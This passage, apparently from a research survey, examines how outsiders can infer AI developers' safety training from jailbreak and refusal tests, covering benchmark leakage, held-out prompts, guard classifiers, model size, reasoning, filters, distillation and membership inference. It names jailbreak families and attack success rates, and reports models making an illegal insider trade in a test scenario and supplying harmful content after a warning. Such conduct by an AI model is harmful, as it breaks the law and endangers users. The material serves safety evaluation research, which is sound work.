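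The results behind that average are also mixed. Haiku 4.5 improved from 20 to 81 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests on sensitive topics, but fell from 84 to 76 on WildGuard's harmless prompts and from 91 to 81 on XSTest, which uses safe questions containing alarming words. Anthropic seems to have changed which requests the model refuses rather than making it uniformly more or less cautious. An evaluator who used only OR-Bench could have concluded that training had made the model less cautious, while one who used only WildGuard or XSTest could have concluded the opposite.

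### Checking the inferences against disclosure

The best check would be to compare the attacks a developer says it used in safety training with outside tests of the same model. Such pairs are hard to find for commercial models. A Google DeepMind study, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), comes close. The researchers built training examples from HarmBench using role-play, adversarial text placed before or after a request, and harmful requests hidden in long lists of harmless ones. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

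These examples came from an experiment with Gemma models, and the study doesn't say that they were used to train a released version, so they can't confirm or refute a guess about what Google used to train the Gemma 3 that Mitra tested. They show that familiar disguises still worked on the starting models hundreds of times, but that doesn't prove that Google's earlier safety data lacked such disguises.

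Inferences about GPT-5.6's training can be partly checked because OpenAI said it trained the model against prompt injection with an automated attacker, GPT-Red. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested four published jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and none succeeded more than 3.8% of the time. An outsider who inferred from the low rate for PAIR that OpenAI had trained the model with an automated attacker would have been right. But OpenAI's statement concerns prompt injection, not users' own attempts to jailbreak the model, and the service blocked some attacks before they reached the model. The statement therefore doesn't confirm that training on jailbreaks caused the low success rates.

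Researchers can make a proper comparison with open models, whose safety data they know. In one such comparison, the replacement experiment by Chang and colleagues, the models trained on WildJailbreak gave in to more of the test attacks than those trained on the replacement data, so the obvious inference from behavior to training data failed.

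## Comparisons of known and newly written test prompts

A developer may train a model on the same prompts that outsiders later use to test it, sometimes by accident. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which presents a method for training models to refuse with more psychological care, reports that 37 of SORRY-Bench's 440 base prompts were also in its training data, because both collections drew on the same public datasets. It excluded those prompts from its tests. When a developer doesn't check for such overlap or doesn't disclose it, outsiders have to look for it in the model's behavior.

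One method tests the model on published prompts and on newly written ones of the same difficulty. If the model responds more safely to the published prompts, it may have trained on them. Unlike most statistical tests for benchmark text, this comparison needs only black-box access.

### What the new prompts must match

The difference between a model's failure rates on the two sets has two parts:

*F*(new) − *F*(published) = *d* + *e*

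Here *d* is how much more often the model would fail on the new prompts if it had trained on neither set, and *e* is how much exposure to the published prompts lowers its failure rate on them. Only *e* is evidence about the training data. An evaluator can try to make *d* zero by matching the prompts, or can measure *d* on a reference model that predates the published prompts and subtract it. Subtracting assumes that the new prompts are harder by the same amount for both models.

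The new prompts should match the known ones in topic, in how serious and specific the requested help is, in the disguises they use, in the share of harmless requests, and in how easy the answers are to judge. The simplest way to achieve this is to write one pool of prompts and choose at random which to publish.

If prompts aren't randomly assigned to the published and held-out sets, the published ones may be harder. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 held-out ones. The 28 models tested scored an average of 3.8 percentage points lower on the public questions. Some models could still have trained on those questions, because a difference in difficulty can hide the benefit. The researchers therefore don't use the comparison to test whether models had seen the public questions in training.

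Even if the prompts are perfectly matched, the comparison does not measure any benefit that carries over to new prompts. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned older models on HarmBench, most of the benefit carried over, and *e* was only 1.8 points.

### New requests in place of HarmBench's

To test whether leakage explains newer models' robustness, Xu and colleagues also ran their 13 attacks on HarmBench and on new requests without fine-tuning the models. On HarmBench, attacks succeeded about 60% of the time against two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and about 20% of the time against two newer ones, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap was 40.2 percentage points on HarmBench and 36.0 on the new requests. Because about nine-tenths of the gap remained on the new requests, the researchers infer that leakage explains little of it.

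With the older models as the reference, *e* is about 4 points. This is small, but more than the 1.8 points that deliberate training on HarmBench produced, so a gap of this size can't rule out exposure.

The result also depends on which models are tested. Xu and colleagues published attack success rates for nine models on the new requests, and the table below averages them over the 13 attacks.

| Model | Group in the study | HarmBench | New requests | Change in points |
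|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | 59.2% | 46.3% | −12.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Older | 41.6% | 36.2% | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Older | 56.6% | 51.8% | −4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Older | 61.9% | 59.2% | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | 23.2% | 21.7% | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Newer | 61.6% | 60.6% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Newer | 61.8% | 61.0% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Newer | 35.1% | 43.2% | +8.1 |
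| o1-mini | Newer | 16.8% | 26.2% | +9.4 |

Across all nine models, the newer group's advantage shrank from about 15 points on HarmBench to about 6 on the new requests. Attacks succeeded less often against every older model on the new requests, which suggests that these were slightly easier to refuse. Only Qwen2.5-Max and o1-mini did worse on them. Taken at face value, the 9-point drop is a sign of exposure, and most of it comes from those two models.

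The averages are rough, however. The new set seems to contain only about 50 requests, or 650 attempts per model. Even if all the attempts were independent, chance could move a model's average by about 4 points in either direction. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. The attack AutoDAN-Turbo has a 66% success rate against o1-mini on the new requests in one table and 36% in another. Using the nine-model comparison's rates for all four models lowers the newer models' advantage on new requests from 36.0 to 31.6 points.

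### Two attacks on Qwen2.5-Max

On Qwen2.5-Max, the success rates of LLM-Adaptive and ReNeLLM rose much more than the average, from 0% on HarmBench to 74% and 66% on the new requests. Sampling error can't explain these increases, even with only 50 new requests, because an attack that usually works would almost never fail on all 200 HarmBench requests.

The other eleven attacks succeeded slightly more often on HarmBench than on new requests, at 41.5% compared with 38.4%, whereas they should have done worse on HarmBench if Alibaba had trained the model on its requests. Deliberate exposure also failed to stop these two attacks in the fine-tuning experiment, where they still succeeded 72% and 62% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench. Alibaba might have trained the model on these exact disguises combined with HarmBench requests, but the model would then have had to memorize the combinations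 without learning anything useful about the disguises.

A filter run by the provider would more naturally produce a rate of exactly zero, since a blocked prompt gets no harmful answer. But if the filter recognized the disguises, it should have blocked the new requests too, unless Alibaba changed it between the two tests. If it instead recognized HarmBench's requests, it should have stopped more of the other attacks.

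Measurement error is at least as plausible an explanation. The paper gives two sets of results for Qwen2.5-7B on the new requests. The attack BON succeeded 6% of the time in one set and 52% in the other, and GPTFuzzer succeeded 30% and 78% of the time. Something other than the model's training must have caused differences that large. For instance, an attempt might have been counted as a failed attack if a connection failed or the attack software couldn't read the model's output.

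LLM-Adaptive's results also varied little when Xu and colleagues repeated it on the same questions. The average standard deviation was 0.03, compared with 0.44 for ReNeLLM, and the maximum for a yes-or-no result is 0.5. Because the attack is so consistent, a jump from 0% to 74% probably reflects a change in the setup or the service. Running both sets of requests in random order through the same setup would test this, and saving the raw replies would show whether a filter had affected them.

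### Larger gaps in safety classifiers

Safety classifiers show much larger gaps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Accuracy fell from 87.1% to 41.5% for WildGuard, but only from 56.2% to 49.7% for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. The margin of error for the new set is about 8 points, so the largest drops are too big to be due to chance.

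About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so the public set favored classifiers that rarely flag anything. For example, the overall score of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% on the public set to 24.8% on the new one. The published totals imply that it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so the difference in harmless prompts accounts for nearly all of its drop. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about 30% of the harmful new ones, so its drop needs another explanation.

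The most likely explanation for the gap is that the new prompts were harder. Many of the public prompts made openly harmful requests, whereas Young wrote the new ones to sound like ordinary business, research or security work. Across all the classifiers, the error rate was 96.8% on the business prompts and between 8.9% and 27.8% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. A classifier that had never seen any of these prompts could easily make more errors on the new ones too. Young suggests training on the benchmarks as a possible cause of the gap, but acknowledges that the results can't establish it.

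Rewriting the public requests in the same professional style would make the comparison fairer. If Qwen3Guard caught the rewritten requests but missed new ones in that style, exposure would be a better explanation. Researchers could also search WildGuard's published training data for the test prompts.

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger drop for protectai-v2, a classifier with 184 million parameters. Its F1 score was 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model and 0.000 on 200 from JailbreakBench. They interpret this as evidence of memorization, because the model that wrote the 50 prompts may have repeated public attack patterns. But they don't identify any test prompt in the classifier's training data, and the set they treat as unfamiliar is the public benchmark.

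The score of zero also exaggerates the collapse. Protectai-v2 flagged none of the harmful prompts, but its AUC was 0.600, so it still tended to rate them as slightly more suspicious than the harmless ones. The score also can't be the best available at any threshold, as Neves and colleagues describe it, because half of the JailbreakBench prompts are harmful and flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.667. The classifier may also have learned to look for disguises and injected instructions, which JailbreakBench's plain requests lack. Young found those requests relatively easy for other classifiers, so which kind of prompt is harder depends on the classifier.

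### MLCommons' hidden prompts

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities, has a better basis for comparison. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts drawn at random from one pool. Developers can use the practice set, a tenth of which is public, while the official set is confidential. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve to check for overfitting.

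Because the assignment was random, the two sets should be almost equally difficult. If a system fails on about 5% of prompts and the prompts are independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about half a percentage point between sets this large. A bigger gap in favor of the practice set would be good evidence that the developer had used those prompts or close variants of them. It wouldn't show whether the developer trained the model on them or adjusted an outside filter until the system passed, and equal scores wouldn't rule out either one.

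The newer jailbreak benchmark doesn't yet allow this comparison. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and on disguised versions of those requests. MLCommons keeps the disguised prompts and the identities of the attacks secret, partly so that developers can't train on them. But the plain requests come from the practice set, which the paper describes as public, so a developer could have trained on all 264 without knowing which ones the benchmark would use.

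MLCommons plans to draw future prompts from the official set. To compare results from the two sets, it would have to select both groups of prompts the same way, because the current selection was far from random. The researchers kept practice prompts that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of twelve models, ranked them by how many models had answered safely, and had two people choose from the top 75 for each kind of harm. A random sample of official prompts would differ in difficulty from these practice prompts even if no model had trained on either set. With only 264 prompts per set and a failure rate of about 11%, chance could also produce a gap of around 5 percentage points.

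The judge's errors add more uncertainty. In a check against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The second rate can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because the judge marked only 18.65% of answers to disguised requests there as unsafe. If the judge made errors at the same rates on both sets, the measured gap would be smaller than the true one. But if exposure also changed the style of a model's answers, the error rates could differ between the sets and produce a false gap.

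Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones, which may be evidence about their safety training even without a second set of requests. Training a model to distrust the disguises themselves could have this effect. Maple and colleagues also consider it possible that the models didn't understand some disguises or that the judge misread the answers. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, but a control with harmless requests in the same disguises would help.

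### When the published prompt fails more often

Exposure could also make a model less safe on a published prompt. Aithos' blog post *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* argues this from tests of a scenario that researchers published in November 2023. In the scenario, a model can carry out an illegal insider trade. Aithos wrote 200 rewordings of it, 50 in each of four length groups, and ran every prompt 100 times on each model.

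Qwen 3 made the illegal trade in about 31% of runs with the published wording, and LLaMA 3.3 did so in more than 85%. Both models almost never made the trade with much shorter versions of the prompt, and Qwen 3 almost never made it with much longer versions either. Aithos suggests that training on the published prompt created a narrow weakness. This could happen if, for example, the training data included the prompt alongside accounts of GPT-4 making the trade, though Aithos didn't examine either model's training data.

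Two of the study's results make exposure a weak explanation. Qwen 3 failed at similar rates on new rewordings of about the same length, which it couldn't have memorized. Claude Haiku 3 also failed more often on the published prompt and versions of similar length, although Aithos says this model shouldn't have had access to the prompt. Aithos proposes that the original wording may be unusually good at getting models to misbehave. That would also explain the newer models' failures.

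The 100 runs make each failure rate fairly precise, but they all use one scenario. A stronger test would be to write many scenarios, publish a random half, and compare models trained before and after publication. If failure rates rose or fell only in the later models, and only on the published half, that would be much better evidence of exposure.

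## Model size and other rival explanations

A model may resist an attack family even if its safety training data did not cover that family. Chance differences between training runs or generalization from other safety data can produce this resistance. Causes outside the safety data can also produce it: the model's size, the way it works out an answer, the service around it and the judge that scores its answers. An evaluator can rule out some of these explanations with a suitable control.

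### How size changes attack success

A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters, so a "7B" model has about 7 billion. A disguised request can be more likely to succeed on a larger model, because a larger model can read disguises that a smaller one can't. This is why encoded text worked on GPT-4 far more often than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a larger model may also recognize the harm behind the disguise, which can make the request less likely to succeed. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that more capable models cope better with encoded prompts.

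Harmless requests in the same disguise can again show whether a smaller model simply failed to understand.

The attacker's ability also matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. Success depended on the gap in general ability between attacker and target, and an attacker lost its advantage once the target surpassed it. An evaluator who keeps using the same attacker should expect it to do worse against newer models, even if developers never change their safety data. This could account for part of the rise in resistance to PAIR between GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. More capable targets often have better safety training too, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of the gap. Testing each target with several attackers of different strengths would help separate the two.

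### Size within one model family

Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes the differences between developers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. In most of their tests, they fine-tuned a base model to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and then added a short string of tokens to each text to try to make the model change its answer. They counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so they didn't mistake a failure to understand the task for a lack of robustness.

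Size alone made models more resistant to attack on some tasks but not on others. In recognizing positive film reviews, the smallest Pythia model fell to the main attack almost every time, and the largest less than 20% of the time. In detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

The researchers then trained the models against the attack. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, although each round took more computation. Larger models also generalized better when the researchers moved the added string from the end of the text to nine-tenths of the way through. They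 kept most of their protection, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was well protected when the string came at the start.

Two models can learn from the same kind of examples and differ in robustness because one is larger. An evaluator who finds that a 14B model resists more attacks than a 3B model from the same family can't conclude that the developer trained it on more safety data or a wider variety of it.

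Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's chat versions became steadily more robust with size, unlike the models without safety training. They suspect that the larger models learned more from each safety example. That is plausible, but they didn't have Alibaba's safety data, so they couldn't check whether every size had received the same examples.

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) draws the opposite kind of inference. It reports that larger models were more vulnerable to attacks guided by gradients or token probabilities, that GPT models were less affected, and that stronger safety training may explain the difference. Since OpenAI hasn't published the size of most GPT models, the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training very well.

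Whether larger models appear more or less safe can depend on the test. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of prompts at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. The larger models often opened with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. But in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), attacks succeeded on 63% of 94 questions at 1B and on none at 4B. Deniz and colleagues report jailbreak scores that range only from 48.0 to 53.5 across the four sizes. An evaluator's conclusion about how Google's safety data changed with size could therefore depend on which of these tests they used.

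### Seven models and three ways of scoring them

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) ran 250 prompts on each of seven open-weight models with 3B to 14B parameters. The prompts included direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, attempts to override the model's instructions, and obfuscation such as encodings. A judge model marked each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. The researchers also tried a simple rule that counted a prompt as successful unless the answer was very short or contained a listed refusal phrase.

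| Model | Size | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Refusal-phrase rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Mistral | 7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |

By the first measure, which Niloy and Rahaman treat as the main one, larger models tended to fail less often (rank correlation −0.64, *p* = 0.12). The researchers conclude that size doesn't predict robustness, but with only seven models, even a fairly strong relationship can miss statistical significance. The models also came from five developers, so size varied along with training data and other factors.

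The relationship also depends on the judge. If only fully harmful answers count, the correlation calculated from the published rates becomes about +0.32. Phi-4 moves from third safest to second most vulnerable, although its 2.8% rate reflects only seven such answers.

The refusal-phrase rule produced a clearer mistake. Its list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. The rule made Llama 3.1 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, and an evaluator might have inferred that Meta had weakened its safety data between versions. At least 49 of Llama 3.1's apparent failures were missed refusals of this kind, which account for about 20 percentage points of the 24-point gap. The judge model found no significant difference between the versions.

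The judge model was Phi-4, so it scored its own answers as well as other models'. The researchers hadn't checked its scores against a proper set of human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did. Phi-4 rated 62.3% of the answers to obfuscated requests as at least partly harmful, but only 7.1% as fully harmful.

An evaluator can control for this by saving the answers, scoring them with several judges and having people label a sample. Agreement between automated judges isn't enough. Deniz and colleagues report a correlation of 0.985 between two judges across all their scores, but those scores cover very different tests and models, so the judges could still disagree about which of two similar models is safer.

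### The Qwen3.5 series

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family seems to provide a cleaner comparison. Deniz and colleagues tested seven sizes and say that models within a family share the same post-training. Higher scores in the table are better. The last column averages nine tests that consist mostly of harmful or offensive prompts without jailbreaks.

| Qwen3.5 model | Jailbreak resistance | Harmless requests | Safety without jailbreaks |
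|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 54.5 | 69.0 | 94.8 |
| 2B | 62.8 | 72.9 | 96.3 |
| 4B | 98.6 | 78.5 | 85.2 |
| 9B | 98.8 | 78.7 | 86.6 |
| 27B | 99.5 | 79.6 | 85.6 |
| 35B | 98.7 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| 122B | 99.2 | 79.0 | 85.4 |

The jailbreak scores of the models from 9B to 122B all lie between 98 and 100. Deniz and colleagues infer from such plateaus that above about 4B, training matters more than size. But the 35B and 122B models use only about 3 and 10 billion parameters per token, so the range of sizes is narrower than it looks.

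The scores may also be flat because of a ceiling effect. If every model resists nearly every attack, the test can't show whether one had better safety data. A harder version of the test leaves room for differences. *SafeRI* (2026) reports that PAIR succeeded against Qwen3.5-9B on about 20% of HarmBench requests after one attempt and 25% after ten, whereas Deniz and colleagues recorded 2% for the same model and kind of attack. *JailBound* (2026) found the 9B model easier to break than both smaller and larger members of the family.

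The jump from 62.8 at 2B to 98.6 at 4B is equally hard to interpret. General caution probably doesn't explain it, since the 4B model also did better on harmless requests. A larger model may learn more from the same safety data, but the two models also work differently by default. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes them, the 4B model writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the 2B model answers directly.

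The published test settings limit each response to 2,048 tokens but don't specify a reasoning mode. Qwen's example code for the 4B model allows up to 81,920 tokens. If the model's reasoning used up all 2,048 tokens, the response would end before the model gave an answer, and a judge might well count the attack as resisted. This can't have happened on every prompt, because the 4B model did much better than the 2B model on tests of factual accuracy.

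Another abrupt change between the two sizes suggests a difference in settings. The 4B model scored 41.0 and 29.5 on two tests that use moderation tools to score offensive text. The 2B model averaged 96.3 over nine tests, so it can't have scored below 66 on any of them. If the tools scored the reasoning along with the answer, a model that repeated a prompt's offensive wording while deciding what to do would lose points. Both models can run with reasoning on or off, so testing each both ways, with a much higher token limit, would separate the effect of size from that of reasoning.

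### Reasoning before the answer

The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that reasoning allows OpenAI's models to follow specific policies and better resist attempts to bypass safety rules, so longer reasoning could make a model safer without any new safety data.

Reasoning can also make a model's answers less safe. Latif and colleagues found that a small Qwen3 model gave more unsafe answers with reasoning on, and *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a larger effect. Under jailbreak attacks, Qwen3-8B gave safe answers 75.6% of the time with reasoning off and 52.0% with it on. For Pangu-Embedded-7B, the rates were 84.3% and 42.1%.

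On plain harmful requests, Qwen3-8B was almost equally safe in both modes, at 99.0% and 97.3%. Much of its weakness on disguised requests disappears when reasoning is turned off. An evaluator who tested it only with reasoning on would see it often fail on disguised requests, and might attribute this to safety data made up mostly of plain requests.

Running the same prompts with different amounts of reasoning is a useful control where the service lets users set the amount. Some services always use reasoning or set the amount automatically, so their users can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of training.

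### Filters and hidden instructions

Commercial services often put filters around a model, and an outsider may not be able to tell a filter's refusal from the model's own. OpenAI expects fewer policy violations in production than in its tests of the model alone, because its other safety layers catch some of them.

A filter can even make a model look as if it had trained on a benchmark. The safety classifiers that Young tested did worse on new prompts than on public ones, though the new prompts were probably harder. A service that screens prompts with such a classifier could therefore block more of the public prompts, even if its model had trained on none of them. Larger filters aren't necessarily better. The 2B version of Google's ShieldGemma was right 62.4% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the 9B version, and the smaller of two LlamaGuard models also did better than the larger.

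Evaluators can avoid a provider's filters by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but they still need to read the responses. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* lists Mistral 7B among six models with no successful jailbreaks, but Mistral 7B often returned nothing. The paper attributes the blank responses to a safety mechanism that acts before the model writes anything. A fault in the test software is at least as likely, because Niloy and Rahaman got harmful or partly harmful answers from a Mistral 7B model on 46% of direct requests.

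A provider can produce a similar effect with a hidden system prompt, a set of instructions inserted before every conversation. Niloy and Rahaman added one that told models to refuse harmful requests however the user framed them. Attack success fell by 40 percentage points on both models, to 10% for Mistral 7B and 5% for Llama 3.1 8B. An observer could easily mistake a change of this size for the effect of additional safety training. The exact figures are unreliable, because the study used only 20 prompts per model and the faulty refusal-phrase rule. It also didn't measure how many harmless requests the models refused with the instruction in place.

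Providers do steer models this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the company puts its policy on when to ask for a user's confirmation in the system message, both in ChatGPT and in its developer service, and can update this policy quickly. An evaluator can use the developer service and supply their own system prompt, but the provider may still have added instructions. Adding the same safety reminder to every model wouldn't reliably reveal a hidden one, because a model that already had a reminder would probably improve little, and so would a model with thorough safety training.

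### Missing knowledge and inherited refusals

A model may also fail to help with a harmful request because it never learned the relevant facts. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content in its training data. A model trained on filtered text might try to answer and produce something vague or wrong, which many judges would count as safe. Evaluators can check for this by asking harmless questions that require the same background knowledge, and by counting refusals separately from useless answers. Filtering alone wouldn't explain a clear refusal, although refusals in the pretraining data could.

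Refusals can also come from another model. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's output. If the teacher refused some requests, the student learns from those refusals even if its developer didn't intend to collect safety data. An evaluator who infers that the training data covered those requests is right in one sense, because the data contained refusals of them, but would be wrong to credit the student's developer with designing those refusals.

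A student model trained on a teacher model's output isn't always as safe as the teacher. Deniz and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.4 on the nine safety tests without jailbreaks, while a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on its output scored 73.4. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.6. With jailbreaks, the trained version scored 43.9 and the ordinary one 55.4. The researchers attribute the lower scores to a training method in which the student copies the teacher's finished text and never gets corrections to its own answers. They argue that this makes the student's next-token predictions overconfident, so that small changes in a prompt can change its answer completely. Their strongest evidence is a fall from 56.9 to 2.6 on tests that reword ordinary language tasks, which measure robustness but not refusal.

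A student's low score doesn't show that its developer left out safety data, because later training may have weakened the effects of earlier safety training. An evaluator can compare the wording of the student's refusals with that of suspected teachers. A close match would be evidence that the student inherited its refusals from that teacher, but a poor match wouldn't rule out inheritance, since the developer may have rewritten the refusals or used a teacher that outsiders can't query.

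### Updates behind an unchanged name

Providers can change a model without changing its name. For this reason, Deniz and colleagues recorded the date of each test, and their final tests of commercial models ran from November 7 to December 21. OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of its earlier ones, and warns that the scores may differ slightly from those it published at launch. If an evaluator tests public prompts one month and new prompts the next, the effect of an update between the tests could be mistaken for exposure. Mixing the two sets in random order prevents this, and repeating a fixed set of prompts at intervals can reveal an update.

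A lower score after an update also doesn't show that the developer dropped relevant training data. OpenAI took its two prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 from the same data it used for training, so in this rare case outsiders know that training covered the attacks. Even so, OpenAI reports that the model improved on one test and got slightly worse on the other.

### Did "pro" models get extra safety training?

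*Involuntary In-Context Learning* reports no successful attacks on three "pro" versions of OpenAI's models and infers that their training probably included extra safety work.

Another possible explanation is that the pro versions are the standard models run in a different setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes the pro version in ChatGPT as the GPT-5 reasoning model with "parallel test time compute", which broadly means that the system works on several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI also calls GPT-5.5 Pro "the same underlying model" as GPT-5.5 in a setting of this kind, and generally treats the standard model's safety results as strong proxies for the pro version's. The study tested the pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 through the developer service, so these statements don't cover all of them directly. But OpenAI described the pro versions in the same way before and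 after GPT-5.4, which makes separate safety training for GPT-5.4 Pro less likely.

Extra computation could reduce attack success without any new training. If a single attempt gives a harmful answer 1.7% of the time, a system that makes three independent attempts and follows the majority would give one about 0.09% of the time. OpenAI hasn't said that its system works like this, and attempts at the same prompt wouldn't be fully independent, so the real reduction could be much smaller.

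The standard and pro versions may not differ in how often attacks succeed. No attacks succeeded on either version of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.4 is the only pair with different results. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3 of 172 attempts on the standard version (1.7%) and in none of 175 on the pro version. At the 95% confidence level, zero successes in 175 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.2%, which is higher than the 1.7% measured for the standard version. If both versions had the same true rate, all three successes would fall on the standard one about 12% of the time.

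Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the attempts as independent and the study used only five harmful requests per model. A better test would use many more requests and give the standard model more computation, for example by running it several times and combining the answers. If the standard model then resisted as well as the pro version, computation could explain the result without extra safety training.

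### Controls for each rival explanation

The table lists what each rival explanation predicts and how an evaluator with black-box access could test it. "No" in the last column means that no such test can rule out that explanation for a closed commercial model.

| Rival explanation | Prediction | Black-box control | Can the control exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't understand the disguise | It also fails on harmless requests in that disguise | Harmless requests in the same disguise | Yes |
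| A larger model learns more from the same safety data | Resistance rises with size across many disguises | Compare models of similar size and ability | No |
| The attacker is too weak | A more capable attacker succeeds more often | Several attackers of different strength | Partly |
| The test is too easy | All the models score near the maximum | Harder attacks and more attempts | Yes |
| The model reasons more before answering | Results change with the reasoning setting | Same prompts at each setting, with a high token limit | Only if users control the setting |
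| A filter blocks the attack | Some responses are empty or identical | Inspect the responses; try harmless requests in the same disguise | No |
| A hidden system prompt tells the model to refuse | Results differ between the app and the developer service | Supply a different system prompt | No |
| Filtering removed the relevant knowledge | Answers are vague or wrong, even to related harmless questions | Harmless questions that need the same facts | Yes |
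| Pretraining data contained refusals | The model refuses much as it would after post-training | None | No |
| The model inherited refusals from a teacher | Refusals resemble another model's | Compare wording with suspected teachers | No |
| The provider updated the model | The same prompts give different results on different dates | Random order and a repeated fixed set | Only for updates during the test |
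| The judge made errors | Rankings change with the judge | Several judges and human labels | Yes |
| Training runs differ by chance | Another run on the same data would fail on different prompts | None, because it requires repeated training | No |
| Other safety data generalized to the attack | The model also resists newly invented disguises | New disguises, which can weaken this explanation | No |

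## Membership and dataset inference on post-training data

Refusal rates have many possible causes, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence of training data in how well a model predicts the suspected text. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its examples, so a text that the model predicts unusually well may have been one of them. Membership inference tests whether a single example was in the training data, and dataset inference tests whether a whole collection was. Both require the evaluator to have the text already, so they could help to check whether a developer used WildJailbreak, for instance, but they can't reveal what a private dataset contains.

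### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) queried classifiers sold by companies such as Google and Amazon to try to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where just knowing that a patient's record was included can reveal something private about the patient.

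Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, state the problem as a choice between two hypotheses about a text *x*:

- H₀: the developer removed *x* from the data before training the model.
- H₁: the developer left *x* in the data.

The evaluator computes a score *T* from the model and the text, and rejects H₀ if the score falls in a region *S* chosen in advance. Two probabilities describe the quality of the test:

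false positive rate = P(*T* in *S* | H₀)

true positive rate = P(*T* in *S* | H₁)

The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, multiplying this ratio by the prior odds gives the posterior odds that the model was trained on *x*. Both rates are probabilities over the randomness of training, so H₀ covers every model the developer might have produced without *x*, not just the one it released.

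### Three simple scores

Most scores start from the probability that the model gives each token of the text, given the tokens before it. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, describe three of the simplest:

- Loss is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability of the token that actually comes next.
- The zlib ratio is the model's perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) divided by the number of bits the text takes up after compression with zlib, a common compression program.
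- Min-K% is the average of −log *p* over only the K% of tokens that the model considered least likely.

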